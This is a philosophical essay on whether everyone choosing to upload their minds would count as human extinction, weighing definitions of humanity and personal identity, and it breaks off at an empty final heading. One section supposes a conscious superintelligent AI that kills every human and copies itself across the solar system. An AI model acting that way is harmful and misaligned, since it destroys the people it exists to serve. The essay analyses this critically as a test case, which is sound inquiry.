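# If everyone chose to upload: whether the consented replacement of biological humans would be human extinction

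## The scenario and the three questions it raises

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer. A machine would scan the brain in enough detail for a program to do what the brain did. Nobody has yet uploaded a human being, but if the technique worked and people liked it, everyone alive might eventually choose it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked whether humanity would be extinct in such a world, where no biological humans remain but emulations of human minds continue to operate.

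The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote a report surveying technical work that might keep AI from ending the human species. Among the debates they left out, they list whether it would count as human extinction if everyone chose to be replaced by an upload. They had in mind a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which describes a future in which people replace themselves with digital emulations of their own minds, and a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson, which describes an economy in which such emulations, modified and selected for useful work, do most of the jobs. Critch and Krueger suspected that the answer would make little difference to most safety research of the time, though they allowed that it might matter later. That was reasonable for their purpose, because an engineer can try to stop an AI system from killing everybody without first deciding whether uploads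 are human.

The excuse no longer applies when the scenario involves no killing. Elsewhere in their report, Critch and Krueger point out that humanity could die out on a survivable Earth if the extinction were "somehow willful", and they advise readers to take "human extinction" in some passages as shorthand for involuntary extinction. A world in which everyone uploads by choice combines the two cases they set aside.

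### How uploading would work

The project behind uploading is called whole brain emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides it into recording activity in a living brain, mapping the brain's structure, and building a model that runs.

Recording has to happen while the animal or person is alive. Electrodes or microscopes track the activity of individual neurons, providing data that modellers use to fit their model and later to check it. After death, technicians map the brain. They fix it chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces the neurons through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then give each neuron a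 set of equations. The simplest model neurons add up their inputs and fire when the total crosses a threshold, while more elaborate ones track the ion channels in the cell membrane. Finally, they run the program, preferably with a simulated or robotic body that feeds it sensations and carries out its movements.

An upload is an emulation of one particular person's brain, close enough to the original to think and behave as that person did. A program that merely behaves like the person would not be an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that matches them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may capture the person's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary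 never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Current laboratory methods of mapping a brain destroy it, so uploading by those methods would be destructive uploading. Philosophers also discuss gradual uploading, in which surgeons replace parts of a living brain one by one with artificial parts until nothing biological remains. The patient could in principle stay awake and keep talking throughout, with no obvious moment at which to say that the person had gone. Either procedure would leave one fewer biological human. A scan that left the brain unharmed would add an upload without reducing the number of biological humans.

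### How far brain emulation has got

Google, the Janelia Research Campus and other partners published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system on 3 September 2026. In *A connectomics milestone* (2026), Januszewski and Jain call it the largest brain map to date. Their *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026) puts it at more than 166,000 neurons.

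The New York Times (2024) reported on an earlier simulation of a complete fly brain, which produced the signals for sticking out the tongue when researchers fed it simulated tastes. Sebastian Seung of Princeton, one of the leaders of that mapping project, told the paper that mind uploading was becoming mainstream science, "for a fly, at least". Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how simple the model was. Every neuron had the same threshold, time constant and delay, and the modellers took the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram and multiplied it by a single number found by trial and error. It is striking that this worked at all, but reproducing one reflex is far from reproducing everything a fly does.

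In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of the brain model moving a virtual body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes the work as a first step and still in progress. Two weeks later, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton responded with an experiment, described in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. The team attached a network based on a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained it, and this network also drove the body. A virtual fly's movement is therefore poor evidence that a model of a fly's brain is controlling it. Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly. A connectome gives the number of connections between neurons, but not how much current each connection passes, with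 what delay, or the electrical properties of the cells.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece anyone has mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and that people have fully proofread 104 of the neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

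Money and better software might solve the problem of mapping a brain, but recording its activity looks harder. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They hope researchers can learn from small animals how a neuron's behaviour follows from its structure, and then infer the behaviour of a larger brain mostly from its map. Researchers also don't know which details a faithful emulation needs. It might have to include hormones, the glial cells that surround the neurons, or the slow chemical signals that most models omit.

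Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, judge that detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever, but that AI could bring them sooner by automating the research. That possibility deserves some weight, since software already does much of the brain mapping that was once done by hand.

### The base case and three variants

Discussions of uploading often go wrong because the people in them are imagining different futures. The base case fixes one:

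- Every biological human uploads, and does so destructively.
- Each of them chooses it freely, knowing what the procedure involves.
- Nobody has biological children any more.
- The uploads are faithful: they think and behave as the people did.
- The uploads are conscious, meaning that they have experiences.

People make the choice one at a time, perhaps over a century. No government orders it, and no one votes on the future of the species. Without the condition about children, new biological generations would keep arriving, none of whom had chosen anything. The condition about choice means the process has to last at least until the youngest biological humans have grown up, because an infant cannot make an informed decision. The base case also assumes there are no holdouts, people who would rather stay biological when most others have uploaded, which is a very large assumption about eight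 billion people.

The base case leaves open, by design, whether the upload is the person who underwent the procedure or a new person exactly like them. We can stipulate that the upload is conscious and that the engineering is good, but whether a person survives the procedure depends on what a person is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Each of three variants changes or settles one thing and leaves the rest alone. In the no-experience variant, the uploads talk, work and quarrel just as the originals would have, but they have no conscious experience. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) describes a world that outwardly matches ours in every respect, including its poetry and evenings at the bar, but in which nobody feels anything. Philosophers call such beings zombies. A faithful upload would say it was conscious whether or not it was, so asking it would not settle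 the matter.

In the new-people variant, the uploads are conscious and faithful copies, but they are not the people who chose to upload, who have died. Whether those people's consent was informed depends on what they believed. Someone who expected to wake up in a computer was mistaken about the most important fact about the procedure, while someone who knew she would die and wanted a successor was not.

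The pressure variant alters the choice. No one uses force, but uploads work faster and cost less to keep, wages fall below what it takes to feed a body, and people upload because they cannot afford to stay biological. Hanson's emulation economy is the obvious model. A real future could combine this variant with one or both of the others.

### Three verdicts

One can ask whether any of these futures counts as human extinction, whether it is bad, and whether anyone has acted wrongly. People tend to conflate these questions because the answer to all three is yes in the usual examples, such as nuclear war.

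Whether something counts as extinction depends only on what has ceased to exist. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, considers a world in which everyone voluntarily decides not to have children, and about 120 years later there are no humans. Anyone would call this extinction, but calling it that leaves open whether anything bad has happened. On what Torres calls the equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad. The rival view, which Torres calls the further-loss view, counts the absence of humanity as a loss in itself.

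Badness concerns the outcome, whatever causes it. If an asteroid killed everyone, the outcome would be terrible, but nobody would have done anything wrong.

Wrongness is about conduct, and conduct can be wrong without causing an extinction or even a bad outcome. Suppose an uploading clinic tells a hesitant client that she can return to her body if she dislikes her new life, although it knows her body will no longer exist. The clinic has wronged her, even if she is delighted with the result and billions of biological humans remain.

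Consent plainly bears on that last kind of verdict, since permission separates an operation from an assault. It may also bear on how bad an outcome is. It is much harder to see how consent could affect a head count, because a species still ends even if all its members agree to its ending.

### Terminal and final extinction

Some of the disagreement about what counts as extinction is about words. Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use "humanity" in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. Torres (2025) writes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that most people take human extinction to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, while many futurists also count any successors to the species as part of humanity.

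Torres remedies this in the 2023 essay by giving the different outcomes different names. Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns. Final extinction occurs if the species also leaves no successors. Torres illustrates the difference with a population of genetically engineered "posthumans" who live on after the last ordinary humans have died, which would be terminal but not final extinction.

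The base case is also terminal extinction but not final extinction. Once the last biological human has uploaded and no more biological children will be born, *Homo sapiens* is gone for good, but billions of uploads remain. Terminal extinction has to be permanent. If the uploads later raised biological humans from frozen embryos, the species would have had a gap in its history, and terminal extinction would not have happened.

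The pressure variant and the new-people variant get the same classification, because neither changes who is left. Strictly, the no-experience variant does too, since Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. Torres also has a term for that case, normative extinction, which means that successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres's usage shifts in other writing. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres defines "terminal extinction" as also requiring that humanity leave no successors, and the base case would not qualify under that definition.

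In the 2023 vocabulary, the scenario in Critch and Krueger's question would therefore be terminal extinction but not final extinction. That classification doesn't settle which of the two we should care about. It also assumes that the uploads are successors, beings who come after us, when perhaps they are us.

### Two views of what a person is

Animalism is the view that each of us is a biological organism and lasts only as long as that organism does. On this view, you are the same animal you were as a baby with almost no memories, and you would still exist if an accident wiped out your memories, so long as the animal stayed alive. Destructive uploading kills the animal. A program is not an organism, so for an animalist the person has died, even if the program remembers that person's childhood perfectly. Gradual uploading also kills the animal, but more slowly, because no organism is left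 after the last replacement. In the base case, animalism therefore implies that billions of people die, each with their own consent, and are replaced by new individuals who have their memories.

The psychological view holds that each of us is a mind or self and lasts as long as the right mental connections continue, such as those between a past experience and the memory of it, or an intention and the later act. If such connections can pass through a scan and a program, a faithful upload is the person who chose to upload, and nobody in the base case has died. Two people who accept this view can still disagree about whether a scan preserves the right connections or only produces a good likeness, as in the new-people variant. If a scan does preserve them, the base case differs from every extinction in the fossil record, because *Homo sapiens* would have disappeared permanently while everyone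 who had uploaded was still alive.

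## The view that humanity survives as uploads

It seems odd to say humanity has gone extinct if everyone who uploaded is still alive, with the same memories and friends. Several philosophers who write about humanity's long-term future define "humanity" by what a being can do, what it can feel or how much it matters morally. A faithful, conscious upload would count as part of humanity under these definitions, whether or not it is the same person as the one who uploaded.

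### Why the species might not matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a short argument for this view in a 2013 paper on existential risk, which Finneron-Burns quotes in *‘Humanity’*. He defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than as *Homo sapiens* because he sees no grounds for thinking that the boundary of a biological species "tracks what we have reason to value". Biologists often assign animals to the same species if they can interbreed. By that test, our descendants would belong to a new species if evolution or technology changed them so much that they could not have had children with us. Bostrom says that this need not be a catastrophe and "might well be very desirable", depending on what we changed into.

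People fifty thousand years from now might be as clever, funny and affectionate as anyone alive today, but have chromosomes that no longer match ours. *Homo sapiens* would then have disappeared, yet it is hard to see what there would be to mourn. If there would be nothing to mourn, human extinction is terrible because we would lose something other than the species, such as thought, love or knowledge, which could in principle outlast it.

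That seems right, but it shows only that a species can end without great loss. Uploading takes away much more than the ability to breed with one's ancestors, including bodies and, in the base case, births. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that a successful upload would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. If those four things are what we have reason to value, the base case preserves them all. Someone who also values the body can agree with Bostrom about the chromosomes and still think the base case is a disaster.

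The argument is also about value, so it can't by itself settle how to use the word "extinction". Someone could accept all of it and still call the base case terminal extinction, while believing that nobody should mind it.

### Four definitions

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes extinction as "a world without humans", but if we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants the word "humanity" to include them. He singles humans out because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and arguments. *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, compares this passage with Bostrom's definition, which refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. If we died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, it would fit Bostrom's term, but we would not have given rise to it. The post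 therefore uses the phrase "humanity or its descendants" instead.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. In a footnote, they explain that "human" covers *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Including digital descendants greatly increases the number of future lives at stake. They borrow estimates of about 10¹⁴ future lives if biological people stay on Earth for as long as a typical mammal species lasts, and 10¹⁸ if there is digital life on Earth. For a civilisation spread across the Milky Way, the largest case in their table, the estimate is 10³⁶ without digital life and 10⁴⁵ with it, a billionfold difference.

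In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts from the idea that an existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. She refines the obvious candidate, the extinction of the human species, in three ways. First, the extinction must be premature, because the species will die out eventually whatever we do, if only because the universe will run down. Second, another kind of being could replace us without catastrophe if it had the two properties that she thinks make humans special, intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experiences that go well or badly). Third, she specifies life that originated on Earth rather than life on Earth, because people who had moved to another planet would be no less valuable, while an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for losing us. Her resulting definition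 is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

Greaves is defining a kind of catastrophe, and she then broadens the definition to include terrible futures without extinction. Her wording still shows what she thinks an extinction would have to destroy to be a catastrophe. The table applies her wording and the other three definitions to the base case and to the variant in which uploads have no experiences.

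| Definition | What an upload needs in order to count | Base case | No-experience variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Intelligence | Humanity survives | Humanity survives |
| Ord | The ability to respond to moral reasons | Humanity survives | Depends on whether a being without experiences can be a moral agent |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Moral status at least comparable to ours | Humanity survives | Humanity ends, if moral status requires experience |
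| Greaves | Intelligence and sentience | Humanity survives | Humanity ends |

The uploads all came from human beings on Earth, so they meet the conditions about origin and descent. Faithful uploads are intelligent, because an upload that thinks as a mathematician did can still do mathematics, and they are probably moral agents too. Greaves's definition requires sentience, which the base case stipulates. Bostrom's wording doesn't require sentience, but it covers uploads only if "life" is read broadly enough to include computer programs. On that reading, it also covers a program that reasons well but feels nothing.

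In the new-people variant, humanity survives on all four definitions even though every person who uploaded has died. Humanity has similarly survived the deaths of everyone who was alive in 1850. So someone deciding whether to upload can't learn from any of these definitions whether they will live through it.

### Whether the same people would still be there

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, offers an argument that she could. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who uploads gradually. One way to do it would use tiny robots, each of which attaches itself to a neuron, learns how the neuron responds to its inputs and then takes over its job. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so Dave behaves just as he would have done anyway. Each month the procedure replaces 1% of his brain, and after 100 months none of the biological brain remains. Chalmers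 argues separately that Dave would stay conscious throughout, and here he takes that for granted. The argument then runs:

1. Each month, the man who comes out of the procedure is the same person as the man who went in.
2. If that is true of every month, the man at the end is the same person as the man at the beginning.
3. So the wholly artificial Dave at the end is the original Dave.

Premise 2 relies on the logical rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*, so a critic will probably attack premise 1. The critic must then say that one of the monthly operations killed the person by replacing 1% of his brain with parts that did the same work. Chalmers can also make the steps smaller. If the robots replace one neuron at a time, the critic must say that replacing a single neuron killed him, even though neurons die in all of us and no one thinks that we die with them.

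A critic could avoid this by saying that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly over the 100 months. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and asks why the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would not be slowly killing us too.

The critic has a better case than this suggests, because small steps that each look harmless can add up to a death. Suppose surgeons removed 1% of Dave's brain every month and put nothing in its place. No single neuron's removal would kill him, but after 100 months he would certainly be dead. Chalmers's case differs because Dave's memories, plans and conversation continue throughout. That is an excellent reason to think he survives if a person is a mind. An animalist will reply that Dave was a living organism and that neither procedure leaves one. The argument is therefore unlikely to convert an animalist, and is more useful to people who already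 hold the psychological view but worry that silicon is the wrong material.

Chalmers also gives a version in which Dave stays awake. He argues that replacing one neuron, or a small group of them, does not interrupt Dave's consciousness from one moment to the next, so it is continuous over the whole procedure. Dave therefore has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, and where there is a single stream, the original person has survived. Chalmers thinks this continuity, especially together with continuity of memory and personality, is extremely strong evidence that a person has continued to exist. An animalist would deny that a single stream of consciousness guarantees the original person's survival.

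All of this concerns gradual uploading, which the base case may not allow. With today's laboratory methods, technicians slice up a dead brain, and a program would start running some time later. Chalmers's second argument extends the case for survival to instant uploading by speeding up the procedure. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds, or, at the limit, one that replaces the whole brain at once. Chalmers concludes that since Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading.

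Chalmers admits that the case for continuous consciousness weakens as the pieces get larger. The intermediate stages may also matter. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one at a time, most of us would say it is the same ship at the end, even if they finish within days. A duplicate built from new planks seems to be a different ship. Chalmers considers this the best reply available to someone who thinks that instant uploading is death. He also sets out an argument that it is death, which begins with a scan that leaves the original brain alive. He does not claim to have settled the matter. His instincts favour survival, but he would hesitate before uploading destructively. He would happily upload gradually if staying biological meant falling further behind.

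Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, think this preference for the gradual method is a mistake. They point out that "gradual" is relative. Finishing in 100 days would require replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day would require replacing a million every second. If some speed were too fast for a person to survive, there would have to be either a sharp cutoff or a range of speeds at which the patient partly survived and partly became somebody new. Wiley and Koene find no reason to believe in either, particularly since they assume that every method produces the same artificial brain, atom for atom.

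Wiley and Koene make a similar argument about distance. Even in gradual replacement, the artificial neuron sits 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres from the one it replaces, so the neuron's function has to move that far. Over a whole brain, these moves add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres, and Wiley and Koene ask why a few metres across an operating theatre should then matter. The total proves little, because each neuron's function moves only a fraction of a millimetre. Their stronger argument is to ask why a short jump should be safe and a long one fatal.

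Wiley and Koene conclude that gradual replacement, instant replacement and scanning a dead brain either all preserve the person or all fail to. If they are right, anyone who believes that Dave survived his gradual upload over 100 months should also believe that people survive having their brains sliced with a microtome and scanned. But someone could accept the same argument and conclude that Dave died, if they are more confident that slicing up a brain kills its owner than that gradual replacement doesn't.

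Even if everyone survives uploading, humanity may not. A monastery can cease to exist when its monks all go home, though every monk is still alive. Similarly, billions of people might survive uploading but stop being human. The view that humanity survives therefore also requires that a program can be human, which the four definitions address.

Survival would not by itself make the future good. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter says, as a personal remark, that he is confident fast and slow uploading both preserve identity. But in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he also expects people to place less value on an individual life when anyone can copy a mind as easily as a file.

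### Forced uploading

Suppose a government seized everyone on Earth and uploaded them against their will. As in the base case, the world would then contain conscious, faithful uploads of people who had once been biological. They would have the same intelligence, sentience and moral status as if they had volunteered. Chalmers's argument would also apply to them, because a robot can take over a neuron's function whether or not the patient consents. Anyone who thinks humanity survives in the base case must therefore think it survives here.

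The government would still have committed one of the worst crimes in history. Even if it had killed nobody, it would have destroyed every human body and ended everyone's chance of a biological life, without permission.

Consent doesn't prevent an outcome from being extinction either. In Torres's example, people voluntarily stop having children, and humanity leaves no successors of any kind and is extinct on all four definitions. So if the base case isn't extinction, that is because of what the uploads are, not because everyone agreed to it.

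### An AI that killed everyone

A definition broad enough to cover uploads may also cover AI systems that were never human. Suppose engineers build a conscious AI system that is far more intelligent than they are, and it kills every human being and fills the solar system with copies of itself. The AI originated on Earth and is intelligent and sentient, so under Bostrom's definition humanity has survived, and under Greaves's no extinction of the relevant kind has occurred. The word "life" does not seem to exclude the AI, because if it covers a running program that began as a brain scan, it is hard to see why it should not cover one that began in a laboratory.

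Ord's definition is slightly better because it excludes an AI that could not respond to moral reasons. But many murderers understand moral reasons and ignore them, and we still consider them moral agents. The same could be true of an AI. Greaves and MacAskill require comparable moral status, which a conscious AI might well have. They discuss AI takeover, including cases in which an AI would "eliminate or permanently suppress human beings", among non-extinction outcomes because the future might still contain a vast number of beings.

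None of these philosophers is indifferent to such a takeover. Greaves and MacAskill want society to spend far more on preventing catastrophes from AI, some of which they think could be worse than extinction. The second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. If the AI's descendants led miserable or pointless lives, Bostrom could call the takeover an existential catastrophe without calling it extinction. This is a fair reply to the claim that a broad definition of humanity must make hostile AI acceptable.

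The remaining case is one in which the killer's civilisation turns out very well. Greaves says in a footnote that even if an AI without sentience took over and humanity went extinct, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. Eight billion deaths are a small part of a total that includes billions of years of happiness, but one can accept that and still deny that humanity survived its own massacre. Greaves doesn't claim that it survived either. She calls the event the "extinction of humanity", so even she uses the phrase in its ordinary sense when humans are the victims.

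### Memory, descent and values

Someone who wants to count the uploads as successors but exclude the AI that killed us could require successors to have some connection with us. Descent is the obvious candidate, since it is already in Greaves and MacAskill's definition and, more loosely, in Ord's. It rules out aliens and any intelligent species that might evolve on Earth after we were gone. But it does not rule out the AI. People designed it and probably trained it on human writing, so we gave rise to it, even though it then killed us.

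Continuity of memory is a better test. An upload remembers her own first day at school, whereas an AI may only have read about other people's. The uploads in the base case therefore pass and the killer fails, regardless of what they are made of. But the test can't require every member of humanity to remember a biological life, because any new minds the uploads created and raised would not remember one, just as no baby remembers its grandmother's childhood. A sensible version would instead require each generation to know and teach the next. An AI that grew up among people and outlived them peacefully might then belong to humanity too, which many defenders of the view would welcome. The killer would still fail because it ended that succession.

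A requirement of shared values would also exclude most hostile machines. A faithful upload meets it on the day she uploads but might not later, because uploads could edit themselves and, in a few centuries, come to care about things we would find incomprehensible or repulsive. Chalmers thinks a person can survive even a complete redesign of her mind if it happens one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. Our own values have also changed a great deal since the Bronze Age, and nobody thinks humanity died out along the way. A condition strict enough to exclude everyone with alien or murderous values would also exclude many human beings.

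An upload could also kill everyone else. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a dictator who has his brain scanned and emulated so that his rule can outlast his death. If his upload did this, it would still have his memories, his values and its descent from a human being, so the required connection with us, which was meant to exclude strangers, would not exclude it. On the psychological view, the upload might be the dictator himself. A defender of this view should accept that one human being is left, and that he is a mass murderer, as we would if the last man alive were a biological dictator in a bunker.

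Memory therefore separates the uploads from the AI better than descent or values do, but relying on it somewhat weakens Bostrom's argument. He dismissed species as a criterion because it does not track what we have reason to value, but the machine that killed us could have everything he had in mind, such as intelligence, skill and consciousness. Anyone who excludes that machine because it doesn't share our past must also value a connection with particular people. A critic can then ask why shared memory is the right kind of connection when a shared body, with parents and a birth, is not.

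## The view that humanity ends with the last biological human

Someone who thinks a shared body matters more than shared memories can say that, in the base case, humanity has died out and left behind machines that have its memories. On this view, the uploads are not human, even if they are clever, conscious and happy, and everyone uploaded willingly.

### When the last member dies

The palaeobiologist Michael Hannah, quoted in Odenbaugh's *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* (2023), says that a species goes extinct "when the last individual belonging to that species dies". The base case meets this definition on any view of what a person is. Animalists and defenders of the psychological view disagree about whether you die when you upload destructively, but they can agree that a human animal dies. If you are a mind, you may survive, but the animal that dies was the member of *Homo sapiens*.

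Biologists and philosophers also use "extinct" in other senses. The conference paper *On the Death of Species* sets out three that Delord distinguished in 2007. A species is functionally extinct when it no longer contributes to ecosystem processes, demographically extinct when it has no living members, and finally extinct when the information needed to propagate it has vanished. In the base case, human beings become demographically extinct when the last person uploads. They do not become finally extinct in Delord's sense as long as the uploads keep enough information to make new human beings, which they probably would. (Torres's "final extinction" is a different idea, which depends on whether we leave successors.)

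It is unclear whether growing people from stored genomes after the last upload would bring the species back. In *The Extinction and De-Extinction of Species*, Finkelman and Siipi discuss several ways of understanding animals that scientists create to revive a lost species. On one view, the new animals are copies of the old species and do not belong to it. If so, the people grown from stored genomes would only be copies of human beings, and *Homo sapiens* would still be extinct. This is hard to believe, because such people could live among us today without our noticing any difference.

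### Pseudoextinction

A species can disappear from the fossil record without dying out, which biologists call pseudoextinction. According to Frozen Evolution's *Pseudoextinction*, this happens when the average form of a species changes so much over time that palaeontologists classify the later animals as a new species. In a comment on Daily Nous, Torres calls the human version phyletic extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species.

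The exception can greatly change the number of extinctions counted. In *The importance of phylogenetic analysis for the assessment of species turnover*, Archibald examined three groups of mammals that lived in North America soon after the large dinosaurs died out. Almost 25% of the species disappearances he analysed from the early Paleocene were pseudoextinctions, in which an ancestral species disappeared as it gave rise to a new one.

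The base case looks a little like pseudoextinction, since the uploads come from human beings, nobody massacres anyone, and the Earth always has people who remember its history. But pseudoextinction happens within a lineage of ancestors and descendants, as Memorial University's *Evolutionary species and chronospecies* illustrates. Each animal closely resembles its parents, and the differences build up over many births, so no individual changes species. In the base case, the individuals themselves change completely and there are no births.

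One could answer that an upload is a kind of offspring. This is most plausible in the new-people variant, where the upload is a new individual who owes her existence to an earlier one and resembles her far more closely than a daughter would. Still, she has inherited the contents of a particular brain and has no genes to pass on. Palaeontologists use the term "Elvis taxon" for a later species that looks like an extinct one but does not descend from it. Uploads are not an Elvis taxon, because their resemblance to us is no coincidence. Biologists devised the categories of offspring and Elvis taxon for organisms that reproduce, so uploads fit neither.

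The exception for pseudoextinction therefore doesn't cover uploads as it stands. Anyone who wanted to extend it would have to argue that uploads preserve what we value, which would repeat Bostrom's argument.

### Finneron-Burns's test cases

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks the biological definition is too simple. In *‘Humanity’*, she tests it against three imaginary disasters. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and reproduce but can't rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity ends in all three cases, even though *Homo sapiens* survives.

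She also discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. Frick says the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. In the base case, by contrast, the knowledge survives and the species doesn't.

These examples might suggest that humanity consists of what people can do. If so, uploads could carry it on. Finneron-Burns writes that they could make discoveries, have emotions, live longer than we do, and have more time for games. She also points out that this line of thought can lead to the philosopher Derek Shiller's 2017 argument that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them.

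Finneron-Burns avoids that conclusion by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On this definition, humanity ends if either the bodies or the rest is lost. It therefore ends in all three disasters, and also when uploads replace us, even if they can do everything we can. An AI that killed everyone would clearly have caused human extinction too, so this definition avoids the main problem with the broader ones.

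On this view, if Hell on Earth is human extinction, then humanity would return from extinction when the world government fell, with the same people in it. It seems more natural to say that humanity had survived in a terrible state. When she discusses Frick, Finneron-Burns notes that flourishing could be part of what humanity is, or only part of what makes it worth preserving. Her three disasters seem to support only the second, weaker claim. This makes no difference in the base case, because no human bodies are left, and she and the biologists reach the same verdict.

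She also concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This is much harder to accept than her classification. If the psychological view is right and the scan preserves the person, the base case contains billions of living people who would have died in a nuclear war. One can call both events extinction and still greatly prefer the base case.

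### Why human bodies might matter

Finneron-Burns accepts that she has to explain why human bodies are special, and she takes her answer from Bernard Williams. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argues that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Human beings are important to us, and we can act on that without believing that we matter more than insects to the universe. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

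Philosophers such as Peter Singer object that species membership is not a good enough reason to favor humans, and that we should look instead at properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those properties should matter. If they matter because we prize them, we also prize being human. If they matter because a world with more rationality is simply better, the objector is again assuming a cosmic scale of importance. This is also a reply to Bostrom's dismissal of species, since Williams would deny that we have any deeper reason to value intelligence than to value humanity.

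Williams tests the idea with a story about aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, and they might even conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. People who give humanity no special weight might have to collaborate with them on principle. Those who resist would appeal to species loyalty, which Williams thinks we already rely on whenever we give someone special consideration for being human.

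Finneron-Burns suggests that it may also matter to us that human beings are the ones doing the science and making the music, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli objects in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that this feeling should not guide rational choices, such as choices of policy, unless there is a strong enough reason why the kinship ought to matter to us. This demand is fair, because people have also felt kinship with their own race, and we do not let that settle policy.

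The bioethicist Julian Savulescu compares favouring humans to racism and sexism. The best reply comes from Grau (2016), who defends Williams against him in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they typically made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour human beings usually offer no further reason. Grau thinks that trying to give one would probably fail because, for many of us, concern for humanity is at least as basic as any value that could support it. Someone who demands a reason for caring about human beings can't give a more basic reason for caring about rationality either.

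Savulescu says that his side doesn't need to believe in a cosmic order either, since it can appeal to properties that human beings value. Grau does not object to someone valuing sentience and rationality but not humanity as such, and he declines to say when being human should count, or how much. Grau's reply therefore favors neither side. Kinship can be a legitimate reason without further support, but Bostrom is not mistaken if he doesn't feel it.

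The reply also leaves open whether kinship depends on having a biological body. Williams's aliens are strangers, whereas the uploads in the base case include people's mothers and old friends, or at least perfect likenesses of them. A man whose sister has uploaded may well feel closer to her than to any biological stranger. Other accounts of why we care about humanity's future do not clearly exclude her either. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, thinks that people reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work, which uploads could do very well. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, says that we reasonably care about humanity's fate because we are attached to humanity. That seems true, but people may never have had to decide whether this attachment depends on biological bodies.

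### From what we are to what would end us

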